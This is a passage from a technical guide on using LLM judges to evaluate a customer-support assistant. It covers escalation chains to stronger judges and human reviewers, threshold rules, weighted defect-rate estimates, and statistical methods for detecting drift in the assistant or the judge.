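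A rule that relies too heavily on the judge can make the estimate much worse. Suppose the company decides that passed conversations are almost certainly sound, so it labels 475 flagged conversations and only 25 passed ones. The standard error rises to 2.6 points, almost twice what it would be with no judge. The company probably wouldn't notice, because there is a 54% chance that the 25 passed conversations include no defects. It would then report a defect rate of about 8.0%, give or take 0.8 points, when the true rate is 10%. The same thing can happen with a learned rule if its training labels contain too few of the judge's misses.

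To prove that their intervals are valid, Brawand and colleagues require every item's chance of being labelled to stay above some minimum. They also describe earlier work that blends adaptive and uniform sampling to protect against bad predictions of uncertainty. For the support company, two fixed labelling rates, one for flagged conversations and one for passed ones, capture most of the benefit with little of the risk. Labelling about 200 flagged and 300 passed conversations keeps plenty of labels among the passed ones, where the judge's misses are, and widens the margin on the judge's sensitivity only from 11.1 points to 11.8. Setting a separate rate for each conversation would be worth trying only if the company had enough labels to check that it could predict where the judge goes wrong.

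## Deciding which items go to a stronger judge or a person

The company needs a verdict on each conversation to decide which customers need an apology. Usually, the distilled judge scores every conversation, and its verdict is final where its confidence is high. The rest go to the LLM judge, and people read the ones that the LLM judge can't settle either.

### What a chain costs

*SAGE*'s relative prices are 1 for the distilled judge, 92 for the LLM judge and 154 for a person. If 5% of conversations go to the LLM judge and 0.1% to people, the average cost per conversation is:

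1 + 0.05 × 92 + 0.001 × 154 = about 5.8

Running the LLM judge on everything would cost 92. Even if people cost 100 times as much, the chain would cost only 21.

The saving disappears if the first judge can settle few items. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026), a guide to fast decision-only models, describes a chain whose first judge was close to guessing. The chain escalated 92–100% of items, even though the judge's confidence scores were well calibrated. At a 92% escalation rate, the company's chain would cost about 86.

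Escalating 5% is also too little for the company's own distilled judge, which is wrong on about 15% of conversations by the earlier figures. If its confidence is well calibrated, even its most doubtful yes-or-no verdicts are wrong at most half the time, so escalating 5% of conversations can correct errors in at most 2.5% of all conversations. Escalating 30% could correct many more and would cost about 29, less than a third of the cost of using the LLM judge for every conversation.

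An escalated item has to wait for both judges. In *JEV-as-a-Judge*, Li and colleagues ran a chain from JEV to GPT-6 live on 510 pairs of answers. The median wait was 0.27 seconds, compared with 2.10 for GPT-6 alone. On two new workloads, where JEV escalated 74% of pairs, the chain was hardly faster, with a median of 1.87 seconds compared with 1.91 for GPT-6 alone. A support assistant might be able to hold a reply for two seconds, but it can't hold one until a reviewer is free. If people are the last level, the company needs a default action to take while the item waits for review, such as handing the customer to a human agent.

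Reviewers' time can run out long before the budget does. If a system makes ten million judgements a day, as LinkedIn's does, sending 0.1% of them to reviewers means 10,000 reviews a day. At five minutes each, that would take more than 100 full-time reviewers.

### Setting the thresholds

If the company knows what mistakes cost, it can calculate the thresholds directly. Suppose a review costs $6, a needless refund $20 and a missed defect $100, and the distilled judge gives a conversation a probability *p* of being defective. Passing it then costs 100*p* dollars on average, and refunding the customer costs 20(1 − *p*). The company should pass conversations below 6%, refund those above 70% and have people review the rest. If that leaves more conversations than the reviewers can read, the company can treat a review as costing $10, which narrows the review range to 10–50%. This assumes that reviewers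 are right and the probabilities are well calibrated.

When the costs are unknown, a team can instead limit how much accuracy the chain may lose compared with the stronger judge alone. Li and colleagues do this in three steps:

1. Both judges score about 100 labelled items from the workload where the team will use the chain.
2. For each possible threshold, the team works out which items the first judge would escalate. An item scores −1 if the chain gets it wrong and the stronger judge alone gets it right, +1 for the reverse, and 0 otherwise.
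3. The team picks the lowest threshold at which the average score, minus 1.645 standard errors, is no worse than −0.02.

The allowance for standard error makes the rule strict. On one set of 100 pairs, a threshold of 0.9 lost exactly two points, but the lower bound was −4.3 points, so the rule gave 0.95. Using the lower bound instead of the plain average cut the risk of losing more than two points from about 45% to about 5%. However, the formula understates the uncertainty when the chain and the stronger judge do equally well on all 100 items, because the standard error is then zero even though the true loss could still be as high as 3 points.

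With a threshold fixed in advance, JEV escalated 31% of 1,610 new pairs, and those pairs included 85% of its errors. The chain was right on 93.4% of pairs, compared with 92.5% for GPT-6 alone, and cost 41% as much. But the share JEV had to escalate to stay within half a point of GPT-6 ranged from zero on ordinary preference pairs to 11% on a factuality test and 90% on JudgeBench, where one answer is objectively correct. The chain that escalated 74% of pairs matched GPT-6's accuracy but saved only a quarter of GPT-6's fee. The company therefore has to set the threshold using its own conversations.

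Reported savings can also be slightly too high. *Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?* (2026) used small models to score student work and escalated doubtful cases to larger ones. This cut costs by 49–81% and median waits by 61–82%. The researchers chose the escalation thresholds on the same data they used to measure the savings, though cross-validation suggested that this made little difference.

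### A guarantee of agreement with people

In *Trust or Escalate*, Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024) developed a way to guarantee that LLM judges reach a chosen level of agreement with people. Each judge chooses the better of two answers, or gives no verdict when its confidence is too low.

The method needs a good measure of confidence, and the judges' own probabilities were far too high. Jung and colleagues therefore simulate a group of annotators. They give the judge five examples of one person's preferences and ask for a verdict, then repeat this with examples from four other people. The average probability of the winning answer is the confidence score. Calibration error is the typical gap between a judge's confidence and its agreement with people. On AlpacaEval, a set of chatbot answers, simulating annotators cut GPT-4's calibration error from 0.217 to 0.095. Using examples with random labels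 cut it to 0.113, so most of the improvement seems to come from averaging over several prompts rather than from imitating particular people.

The method starts with a threshold near 1 and lowers it step by step. At each step, it counts how often the accepted verdicts disagree with people in a calibration set, then calculates an upper bound on the true disagreement rate. It stops before the bound exceeds the target. Suppose the target and the allowed chance of failure are both 10%. If 12 of 200 accepted verdicts disagree with people, the bound is about 9% and the threshold can keep falling. With 16 disagreements, the bound is about 11%, so the threshold must stay higher. In a chain of judges, the method sets each judge's threshold using the items that earlier judges declined, and divides the allowed chance of failure equally among the judges.

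Jung and colleagues tested a chain of Mistral 7B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on 1,000 random splits of each dataset, allowing a 10% chance of failure.

| Dataset and target agreement | Pairs given a verdict | Verdicts from GPT-4 | Runs that met the target |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Summaries of Reddit posts, 90% | 55.7% | 43.5% | 90.8% |
| Chatbot Arena, 85% | 63.2% | 17.5% | 91.0% |
| Auto-J, a benchmark for judges, 80% | 42.6% | 28.9% | 90.2% |

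The upper bound made a large difference. With GPT-4 judging Chatbot Arena pairs, only 54% of runs met the target when the threshold used the plain disagreement rate instead.

The guarantee covers only pairs that receive a verdict. On Chatbot Arena, 37% of pairs received none, and sending them all to people at *SAGE*'s prices would cost 57 units per pair, far more than the rest of the chain in the earlier example. Those pairs are also harder for people to judge. On average, 81.5% of annotators agreed with the majority on the pairs the chain left undecided, compared with 90.2% on those it judged, so one reviewer's opinion may not settle the undecided pairs.

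Simulating five annotators is expensive too. On Chatbot Arena, the chain cost 2.8 times as much as asking GPT-4 once about every pair. With a single prompt per judge, it cost 34% less than GPT-4 and covered almost as many pairs.

The guarantee assumes that the calibration set comes from the same source as the new items. In one test, Jung and colleagues calibrated the chain on some chatbots and used it on others. It still met every target in more than 90% of runs, although the theorem doesn't cover this case. The guarantee also covers only average agreement, so a judge that passes everything can meet it when defects are rare. Such a judge would also satisfy Li and colleagues' two-point rule. For rare defects, a team needs a separate limit on the share of defects that the chain misses.

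Two newer methods also limit the error rate among accepted verdicts. *SCOPE* (2026) does this for comparisons between two answers. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) evaluates uncertain items in a second way before declining to judge them, so it reaches a verdict on more of them.

### Predicting which judge will be reliable

A team can train a separate model to predict when a judge will be right, instead of relying on the judge's stated confidence. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Who Judges the Judge?*, did this at Wells Fargo with ten LLM judges. For each judge and criterion, they trained a set of decision trees on human-labelled examples. The trees use text features such as length, readability and topic to predict whether the judge's score will be close to the human score. For each new item, the system picks the judges with the highest predicted reliability and averages their scores,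 giving more weight to the more reliable ones.

The system's scores for whether an answer is supported by its retrieved documents had a Kendall's tau of 0.68 with the human scores. The best single judge reached 0.63, a plain average of all ten judges 0.58, and a fixed weighting learned from human labels 0.65. Choosing judges for each item added about 0.03 over the fixed weighting. Some of the patterns the system learned were easy to understand. For example, it rarely chose Gemini 2.0 Flash for long unsupported answers, which that judge often gave full marks.

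The predictions need only the text, so a team could use them to choose which judge to call, or to send an item straight to a person when every judge looks unreliable. The researchers didn't test escalation, but the predicted reliability was lower on the items where their panel failed. The support company probably has too few labels for this approach, and the predictors transferred only partly to new subject areas.

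### When almost every flag is false

Suppose the company wants to find a much rarer defect, such as the assistant revealing another customer's address, which happens in 0.1% of conversations. Its LLM judge still catches 80% of defective conversations and wrongly flags 10% of sound ones. Of 100,000 conversations, 100 are defective. The judge flags 80 of those and 9,990 sound ones, so only 0.8% of its 10,070 flags are right. At five minutes per flag, reviewers would spend more than ten hours on each defect they found.

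For half the flags to be right, the judge could wrongly flag only 0.08% of sound conversations. Requiring several checks to agree can bring the company closer to that. If three checks each had the judge's error rates and made unrelated mistakes, all three would flag 51 defective conversations and 100 sound ones, so about a third of the flags would be right. But the company would miss almost half of the defective conversations, and real checks share many mistakes.

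### MagicSchool's false alarms

MagicSchool, which makes AI tools for schools, has 21 LLM judges, each checking for one kind of failure, such as ignoring a student in distress or giving unearned praise. The judges work after the event, and their flags go to analysts who decide whether to change the product. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse and colleagues, 2026) reports that false alarms came to dominate the analysts' queue. A second LLM re-examined 140,000 flags from six months and failed to confirm 94% of them.

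The team made three kinds of change:

- **Unanimous panels.** The same model applies the same rubric up to five times, and analysts see a flag only if every run fails the response. The panel stops at the first pass, so most responses need little more than one call. Split decisions go into a separate record with lower priority.
- **A choice of model for each judge.** Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best on many questions of tone and teaching, and GPT-5.4 on mathematics and structure.
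- **Softer rubrics.** A failure now has to be unambiguous, affect most of the response or show in the response as a whole, depending on the judge. For example, three phrases of praise used to be enough to fail a response. Now there must be at least five, they must crowd out the teaching, and the problem must be obvious on a careful first reading.

The team tested the changes on 2,482 synthetic edge cases. It also wrote 570 severe failures that the judges should always catch, 12 to 79 per judge.

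| | Before | After |
|---|---:|---:|
| Flags on the edge cases | 4,002 | 88 |
| Correct flags | 24 | 43 |
| Share of flags that were right | 0.6% | 48.9% |
| Severe failures caught, range across judges | 73–100% | 100% |

The softer rubrics probably helped most. The team didn't test each change separately, but its records suggest this, and five of the judges still use a single run. For three judges, requiring three runs to agree without changing the rubric cut flags by only about 40%. These judges had flagged fewer than 2% of cases, so if the runs had made unrelated mistakes, requiring agreement would have removed nearly all the false flags. Repeated runs of one model evidently make many of the same mistakes.

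The test for severe failures helped during development, for example by leading the team to reject a rubric that passed a response ignoring a student who said everything was falling apart. But the 100% catch rate is weaker evidence than it looks, because the team kept a severe case only if several LLM judges also recognised the failure, which removed the failures that such judges tend to miss. The team also dropped borderline cases and used the same set to choose the final rubrics. Even without these problems, one judge catching all 12 of its cases would only show that its true catch rate is probably above 73.5%.

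The rise in precision is also uncertain, because the team tuned the judges on the same edge cases and checked the old flags partly with fixed rules but the new ones entirely by hand. The fall from 3,978 false flags to 45 is too large for these problems to explain, but precision on real traffic could be well below 49%, because real failures are rarer. Nobody labelled the edge cases that the judges passed, so the share of ordinary failures the judges miss is unknown. Rohlfs and colleagues accept that risk for a queue of possible product improvements, but say the design would be wrong for blocking harmful messages as they appear.

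### Confident mistakes never reach review

When the distilled judge is confident but wrong about a conversation, the conversation doesn't reach the LLM judge or a person, so the mistake isn't corrected and the records show no disagreement. Some inputs produce many such mistakes. Among pairs where JEV's confidence was between 0.90 and 0.95, it was wrong on 26 of 151 when the worse answer was more elaborately written, compared with 7 of 136 when the two answers had the same style. On long answers with no reference to check against, its average confidence was 0.91, but it was right only 53.5% of the time.

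Escalating more items may not help if the stronger judge makes the same mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* checked three LLM judges' verdicts on JEV's 84 most confident errors on graded criteria. They gave the same wrong answer in 96% of cases, compared with about 50% if their errors had been unrelated. Chains that started with JEV and escalated to these judges beat the best single judge by at most 2.7 points, even with thresholds chosen in hindsight. Some of JEV's errors may actually be doubtful labels, because human raters had disagreed on most of the items that had several raters.

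Li and colleagues found that escalation helped much more on JudgeBench, where GPT-6 corrected 60 of JEV's 75 errors, probably because GPT-6 can work out answers that JEV can't. A stronger model has no such advantage when people grade by conventions that the rubric leaves out. Escalating to a stronger judge should therefore help the company most with conversations that need careful checking against policy, and least with matters such as tone. Doubtful cases about tone and similar matters should go to people.

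To find confident mistakes, people have to label a random sample of the conversations that each automated judge decided without escalating them. If the company escalates 5% of conversations, about 13% of the distilled judge's remaining verdicts are wrong. A sample of 400 would measure that share to within about 3 percentage points. Reviewers should label the sampled conversations blind, mixed in with the doubtful ones.

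### Turning reviewed items into a rate

The doubtful conversations contain a higher share of defects than conversations overall, so simply averaging their labels would overstate the defect rate, as it would in a sample that oversamples flagged conversations. The same problem affects any process that gives people only selected cases, including Meta's review of disagreements between its judge and its reviewers.

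Suppose the company's chain handles 100,000 conversations. People label the 100 that reach them, plus random samples from the other two levels. Each label's weight is again one divided by the chance that its conversation was selected.

| Settled by | Conversations | Labelled | Defective | Weight | Estimated defects |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Distilled judge | 95,000 | 400 | 34 | 237.5 | 8,075 |
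| LLM judge | 4,900 | 50 | 20 | 98 | 1,960 |
| People | 100 | 100 | 50 | 1 | 50 |
| Total | 100,000 | 550 | 104 | | 10,085 |

The weighted estimate is 10.1%, with a margin of error of about 2.7 points. Using the reviewers' queue alone would give 50%, and the unweighted total would give 19%. The 450 extra labels add only about 0.7 units to the average cost per conversation. Most defects are among the conversations that the distilled judge settled, so a company that sampled only the other two levels could not estimate the total.

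Random samples of this size can't measure very rare defects. If 0.1% of the settled conversations were defective, a sample of 400 would contain none about two-thirds of the time. If the company found none, it could conclude only that the rate is probably below 0.75%. It would need about 3,000 conversations in a row without a defect to lower that limit to 0.1%. MagicSchool stopped using random production samples in its benchmark partly because they contained too few real failures. It relies on reports from users to find kinds of failure that its invented cases don't cover.

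## Detecting drift and finding its cause

Suppose the support company's LLM judge has flagged about 17% of conversations for months and then flags 20% for several weeks. If the judge's error rates have not changed, the true defect rate has risen from 10% to about 14%. But the judge would also flag 20% if the defect rate had stayed at 10% and the judge had begun to flag 13% of sound conversations instead of 10%. The company may need to withdraw its latest release in the first case and should leave the release alone in the second. Both cases are examples of *drift*, which is any change over time in the assistant, its traffic, the judge or the human standard that alters what a score means.

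### What can change, and which check shows it

| What changes | Check that shows it | Check that can't show it |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant gets worse | Human labels on a random sample of new conversations | Anchor set, which contains only old conversations |
| Customers ask about different things | Share of traffic and defect rate for each topic | Anchor set |
| The LLM judge's model or prompt | Anchor set | Flag rate on live traffic, which may move for other reasons |
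| The LLM judge is the same but misreads new kinds of conversation | New human labels compared with the judge's verdicts | Anchor set |
| The distilled judge no longer fits the traffic | LLM judge's verdicts and human labels on a random sample | Anchor set, and the distilled judge's own confidence |
| Reviewers apply a different standard | Old conversations that reviewers label again without knowing it | New human labels alone |

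A change in the mix of topics can make the assistant look worse. Suppose 30% of conversations about billing disputes have defects, against 9% of other conversations. If disputes grow from 5% to 15% of traffic, the overall defect rate rises from 10% to 12%, although the assistant handles every topic as well as before. To check for this, the company can weight each topic's current defect rate by its old share of traffic. If the result is still about 10%, the new mix explains the rise.

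An anchor set can't show that an unchanged judge is failing on new traffic, because the new conversations aren't in it. Kleinkop, Janusko and colleagues (2026), in *PromptOps*, measured such a failure with GPT-5.4 nano as the judge. The judge scored 500 consecutive turns from e-commerce chatbot conversations, in which the mix of human scores changed abruptly after turn 214. With one way of tuning the prompt, the judge's typical error on a five-point scale was 0.37 in the 51 turns before the change and 0.66 in the 51 turns after it. The model and prompt were the same throughout, so re-scoring old conversations would not have revealed the increase. Tuning seems to have fitted the prompt too closely to the earlier turns, since its error went from 58% below the untuned prompt's to 12% above it.

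The distilled judge has the same weakness, and it may be worse because its training covered a narrower range of conversations. Its weights don't change unless the company changes them, but it can become less accurate as the traffic changes. To check for this, the company can send a random sample of 400 conversations a week to the LLM judge, which normally agrees with the distilled judge on 94% of them, give or take 2.3 points. Agreement can fall because the traffic has changed or because the LLM judge has, and the company can use the anchors to tell which. If the LLM judge's verdicts on the anchors have moved too, the distilled judge may simply be reproducing the verdicts the LLM judge used to give.

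A change in the reviewers' standard is easy to mistake for a decline in the judge's performance. Suppose reviewers become stricter and call 14% of conversations defective instead of 10%. If the judge flags only a tenth of the additional 4% of conversations, its measured sensitivity drops from 80% to 60%, even though neither the judge nor the assistant has changed. The company can't detect this from labels on new conversations alone. It has to add unmarked old conversations to the reviewers' queue and compare the new labels with the original ones.

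### Judges that change without notice

Many teams call their judge through a provider's API, using a model name that can point to different versions over time. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined nine providers. All nine offered dated or numbered versions, but only two published a list of which version each general name currently pointed to. DeepSeek, for example, has kept the name "deepseek-chat" since May 2024 while moving it through several versions.

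Naming a dated model version in the code helps, but the provider can still change the software or hardware that runs the model. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a cheap check. It sends the model the letter "x", asks for one token and records the probabilities the model gives to the most likely tokens. A statistical test then compares the averages of repeated readings from two periods. In tests on open models, this could detect a single step of fine-tuning. Hourly checks of 189 endpoints over more than four months found 37 suspected changes. At GPT-4.1's prices, these checks cost about 14 cents per endpoint per year.

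Only 23% of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned token probabilities. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) presents a method that detects changes using only the model's output. The method searches for prompts where a tiny change in the model greatly alters which token it outputs, then regularly samples responses to those prompts.

Both methods detect changes to the endpoint, but the company needs anchors to tell whether the endpoint's verdicts have changed. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, compared old and new versions of five judges on 977 Brazilian exam essays marked out of 1,000. All five version changes shifted the scores, by between 19 and 133 points, and not always in the same direction. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave scores 45 points higher than Sonnet 4's, while Sonnet 4.6 gave scores 133 points lower than Sonnet 4.5's.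 Scoring the same 20 essays with both versions had at least an 86% chance of detecting each of the four larger shifts, but the 19-point shift needed about 100 essays.

Yes-or-no verdicts carry less information than marks out of 1,000, so the company needs more anchors to detect a small change. If an unchanged judge's occasional reversals are equally likely in either direction, at least six verdicts have to change in one direction, with none changing in the other, for the result to be significant at the 5% level. With 100 anchors, a change has to affect about 8% of the verdicts to have an 80% chance of reversing at least six. The stricter judge in the opening example would reverse only about three of the 100, and the company would need roughly 270 anchors to detect it. A cheaper solution is to have the judge also give each conversation a probability of being defective, because a small shift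 can show up in the probabilities before it changes many verdicts.

The company should also check the spread of scores and the changes in each direction, because the average change can hide problems. New misses and new false flags can cancel out. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, found that Mistral Small 3.2 gave 93% of research proposals the same score, a failure that the average shift from version 3.1 didn't reveal.

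### Why repeated tests raise false alarms

An ordinary significance test at the 5% level has a 5% chance of a false alarm each time a team runs it. If the team tests 20 separate weekly samples, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%.

Adding each week's data to one growing sample lowers the chance of a false alarm, because successive tests share most of their data. But the chance still reaches about 25% after 20 tests and 37% after 100, and it approaches 100% as testing continues. The threshold allows for random variation in a single test at a chosen time, but a team that tests after every observation and stops at the first crossing gives that variation many chances to cross the threshold.

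A company that tests for drift once a week can keep its yearly chance of a false alarm to about 5% by running each of the 52 tests at the 0.1% level. Each test then raises an alarm only if its own evidence is strong, so a small change that persists for months may never trigger an alarm.

### A running bet that nothing has changed

An *e-process* accumulates evidence of drift, and the company can check it at any time. It works like the money of a gambler who starts with $1, can't borrow, and plays a game that is fair as long as nothing has changed.

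Suppose the company repeatedly draws one of its sound anchors at random, and the unchanged judge flags 10% of them. Before each draw, the company bets that the judge will flag the conversation. Its money is multiplied by 1.9 if the judge flags it and by 0.9 if the judge doesn't. With an unchanged judge, the average factor is 0.10 × 1.9 + 0.90 × 0.9 = 1, so the company can't expect to profit. If the judge begins to flag 30% of sound conversations, the money tends to grow quickly.

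| Anchors scored | Unchanged judge: flags | Money | Changed judge: flags | Money |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 10 | 1 | $0.74 | 3 | $3.28 |
| 20 | 2 | $0.54 | 6 | $10.76 |
| 30 | 3 | $0.40 | 9 | $35.31 |

The company raises an alarm when the money reaches $20. If the judge hasn't changed, the chance that this ever happens is at most 1/20, however long the game lasts and whenever the company looks. This result is called Ville's inequality. If many gamblers played the game and each stopped on reaching $20, they couldn't hold more than $1 each on average, because the game is fair. But if more than one in 20 of them had $20, the average would be above $1.

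The size of the bet can depend on earlier results but not on the next one. A large bet works best when the change is large. If the judge's false-flag rate rises only from 10% to 13%, the bet in the table loses money, and even the best bet size typically takes about 530 draws to reach $20.

A long quiet period also delays detection. After 300 draws with the usual 10% of flags, the company has a hundredth of a cent left. If the judge then starts flagging 30%, reaching $20 takes about 103 draws instead of 25. *E-detectors* (2022) develops a remedy, and one version adds a new dollar to the pot before every draw. Setting the alarm at $1,000 then guarantees an average of at least 1,000 draws before a false alarm, but one will come eventually. *Universality of e-detectors for ARL control* (2026) shows that methods built on e-detectors can't reach their average through a cluster of early false alarms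 followed by a very long wait, which an average alone wouldn't rule out.

### Telling a worse system from a changed judge

*Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) uses two sets of e-processes to decide whether an alarm comes from the system or the judge. A cheap judge, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scores every item, and a strong judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scores a random 30% of them. As in PPI, the strong judge's scores correct the cheap judge's bias. For each combination of topic and quality, such as the helpfulness of creative writing, the main monitor tests whether the average score has fallen more than 0.05 below its healthy level, on a scale from 0 to 1.

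The strong judge also re-scores an anchor with frozen human labels after every fifth item. Li converts the difference between the two scores into a number between 0 and 1:

gap = (judge's score − human score + 1) / 2

Before monitoring begins, the average gap over all 200 anchors gives a baseline. The money in a bet that the judge has become harsher is multiplied at each anchor by:

1 + stake × (baseline − gap)

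A second bet reverses the sign to detect a more lenient judge. Five qualities and two directions make ten bets, and an alarm is raised when any one of them turns $1 into $100. Each has at most a 1% chance of doing so by luck, so the chance of ever raising a false anchor alarm is at most 10%. The main monitor allows another 10% chance of a false alarm, divided among its own bets.

The rule for attributing an alarm has three outcomes:

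1. If neither monitor raises an alarm, there is no verdict of drift.
2. If the anchors raise an alarm before the main monitor or within a set number of items after it, the verdict is "judge". This also applies if only the anchors raise an alarm.
3. If the main monitor raises an alarm and the anchors don't do so within that period, the verdict is "system".

A decline in the system doesn't affect the anchors, so the chance of wrongly blaming the judge for it is at most 10%. There is no such limit on the chance of wrongly blaming the system for a change in the judge. A harsher judge lowers the scores of both the anchors and the live items, and the rule attributes the drop to the system if the main monitor raises its alarm too long before the anchors trigger theirs. If the system and the judge both change, the verdict is "judge", because the main monitor relies on scores from a judge that the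 company can no longer trust.

### How well the rule worked

Li tested the rule on 1,498 assistant responses from the HelpSteer2 dataset and 1,498 summaries from TL;DR, a dataset of Reddit posts. Each simulated stream had 1,200 items with a change after item 300, and Li ran 60 streams for each condition. In one condition, Gemini 3.5 Flash replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro as the strong judge, which raised most average scores by up to 0.07. In another, Li kept the same model but used a stricter prompt, with an instruction to choose the lower score when in doubt. This lowered average scores by up to 0.15 on HelpSteer2 and 0.23 on TL;DR.

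| Result with 200 anchors, one after every fifth item | HelpSteer2 | TL;DR |
|---|---:|---:|
| Version change attributed to the judge | 60 of 60 | 50 of 60 |
| Strict prompt attributed to the judge, waiting 50 items | 91 of 120 | 115 of 120 |
| Strict prompt attributed to the judge, waiting 300 items | 110 of 120 | 120 of 120 |
| Worse system attributed to the system | 41 of 60 | 56 of 60 |
| Drift-free streams with a false anchor alarm | 2 of 60 | 2 of 60 |
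| Drift-free streams with a false alarm from a rolling z-test | 75% | 67% |

The version change is the easier test because it made the judge more lenient. The main monitor detects only falling scores, so the change was very unlikely to be mistaken for a decline in the system. The 60 out of 60 may also include two lucky early alarms, since Li's comparison with other detectors reports a detection rate of 97%. With only 50 anchors, one after every 20 items, the monitor detected the version change in 4 of 60 streams on each dataset.

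The strict prompt is a better test because it pushes both monitors towards an alarm. Half of its 120 streams also contained a worse system, and "judge" counts as the correct answer in those streams. Waiting for 300 items instead of 50 cut the wrong attributions on HelpSteer2 from 29 to 10. The longer wait delays blaming the system, but it did not increase how often the judge was wrongly blamed. On a busy service, 300 items may take only a few minutes.

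With too few anchors, the attribution can be wrong more often than right. Li also simulated a judge that scored everything about 0.25 lower. With 50 anchors, one after every 20 items, the rule attributed the drift to the system in 48 of the 60 HelpSteer2 streams where only the judge had changed. This happened because the main monitor received scores from the altered judge much faster than the anchors could reveal the change. A team that samples more items for the main monitor therefore has to score more anchors too, or wait longer before deciding.

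After every new anchor, the z-test compared a rolling window of anchor gaps with the baseline at the 5% level. On HelpSteer2, 16 of its 60 alarms came before the change. Page–Hinkley, a classic change detector, avoided most false alarms after Li tuned its threshold on drift-free streams, but it caught the version change in only 8% of HelpSteer2 streams and 40% of TL;DR streams.

If having the strong judge score every item costs 1, monitoring cost about 0.64: 0.125 for the cheap judge, about 0.30 for the 30% sample and 0.20 for the anchors. The 110 correct attributions out of 120 were made after the 300-item wait, which raised the total to between 0.68 and 0.71 on HelpSteer2. A configuration that cost 0.21 sampled the strong judge sparingly until evidence of a problem accumulated, but it missed most system regressions. At *SAGE*'s prices, where a distilled judge costs about 1% as much as its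 teacher, the main configuration would cost about 0.51.

### Real scores in simulated streams

The judges' scores and the human labels are real, but Li collected the scores once and replayed them in different orders. The 60 successful streams are all replays of one version change, so they provide little evidence of how often the method would catch other changes. The new version was also a different, smaller model, and a provider's unannounced update might be subtler.

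Replaying also removes some of the noise in a live system, because each anchor gets the same score every time a given version judges it, while a real judge may vary between runs. The worse system is artificial too, since Li created it by filling one topic, from a single point onward, with items that the strong judge scored low and the cheap judge scored high. A gradual decline, or one that the cheap judge could partly detect, might give quite different results.

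Li compares each gap with the average over all 200 anchors, so differences between anchors add noise. Comparing each new score with the same judge's earlier score on the same anchor, as in Sunkavalli's test with 20 essays, would remove much of that noise and may be a more efficient way to use the anchors. On HelpSteer2, the anchor alarm took a median of 498 items, or about 100 anchor scorings, to detect the version change. At a fifth of a cent per verdict, the support company could re-score all 100 of its anchors at once for 20 cents.

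The guarantee also depends on the human labels staying correct. If the company changes its refund policy, old labels may contradict the new rules, and a judge that follows the new policy will look as if it has drifted.

### Problems in a single topic

A serious problem in a small topic barely moves an overall average. Suppose the assistant handles 20,000 conversations a week, 5% of them about refunds, and the defect rate for refunds jumps from 10% to 30%. The overall defect rate rises by one percentage point. The distilled judge's overall flag rate rises from 19.5% to 20.1%. That increase is about twice the weekly standard error and is easy to dismiss as noise. For refunds alone, the flag rate rises from 19.5% to 31.4%, an increase of more than nine standard errors.

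Li found the same effect with a mild decline in one topic. A monitor that pooled all topics never detected the decline, whether the strong judge sampled 10%, 20% or 30% of items. Separate monitors for each topic detected it in half of the streams when the judge sampled 20% of items, and in about 72% when it sampled 30%.

False alarms become more likely as the company watches more topics. If it checks 20 topics every week, an alarm set at two standard errors would go off about once a week even if nothing had changed. Raising the threshold to four standard errors lowers the chance of any false alarm in a year to about 7%, and the refund problem would still be obvious. Ordinary swings in traffic will add some variation, so the company should look at a few months of past data before setting the threshold.

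Topic monitoring works only if the judge can detect the defect. If the judge misses the new refund errors, its flag rate for refunds may not change. Li's anchors are pooled across topics, so a change in the judge that affects only refunds could easily go undetected there too. With 100 anchors and 20 topics, the support company has about five per topic, far too few to monitor each topic separately.

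### Netflix's weekly comparison with people

Netflix compares its judge with fresh human labels every week. Kong and colleagues describe a sample of about 300 explanations, with fixed proportions that passed the judge on the first attempt, passed after revision or were dropped by the system. The sample favours newly added titles, which are most likely to contain something unfamiliar to the judge.

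The team scores the judge and each rater against the raters' majority label, on measures such as the share of bad explanations they reject. The judge may score no more than two standard deviations below the average rater. If three raters reject 84%, 88% and 92% of the bad explanations, the average is 88% and the standard deviation is 4 points, so the judge must reject at least 80%. The team applies this rule to the whole sample and separately to new titles.

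The limit adjusts to difficulty, since people disagree more in a week of hard cases and this gives the judge more leeway. But a standard deviation from three raters is very imprecise, and the true spread could plausibly be anywhere from half to six times the estimate. One careless rater could widen the range enough to hide a failing judge. On the other hand, each rater's vote helps set the majority verdict, which raises the raters' scores and makes the comparison a little harder for the judge.

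During a five-week live test, the judge stayed within the limits on every measure, including on new titles. This is mildly reassuring about the judge but doesn't test the alarm, because there was no known failure to detect. Reviewers who read the sampled explanations still found problems in particular genres, such as comparisons between two stand-up specials that had similar tags but came from very different cultural contexts. Such problems didn't necessarily change the agreement measures.

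Kong and colleagues treat a lasting fall in the first-attempt pass rate for explanations as a sign that the generator has got worse, but a stricter judge would produce the same fall. Their weekly human labels could reveal a change in the judge, although an anchor set would do so sooner and more cheaply.

### A schedule for the support company

| When | Check | Reason to investigate |
|---|---|---|
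| Daily | One-token test of the LLM judge's endpoint, if it returns probabilities | Its output probabilities have changed |
| Weekly | LLM judge re-scores all 100 anchors | Average score has moved by more than 3.3 standard errors, or the scores have bunched together |
| Weekly | Distilled judge's flag rate in each of 20 topics | Any topic has moved by more than four standard errors |
| Weekly | LLM judge scores 400 random conversations | Its agreement with the distilled judge is below 90% |
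| Weekly | People label 125 random conversations, blind to the judges | A running bet on missed defects reaches $20 |
| Quarterly | Reviewers relabel 50 old conversations mixed into their queue | They call clearly more or fewer of them defective than the original reviewers did |

The LLM judge's 500 weekly verdicts cost about $1 at the price Chang and colleagues paid for GPT-5. The human labels cost $18 each, or about $2,250 a week, which is almost all of the total cost. Every four weeks, they also add up to 500 recent labels for correcting the defect rate.

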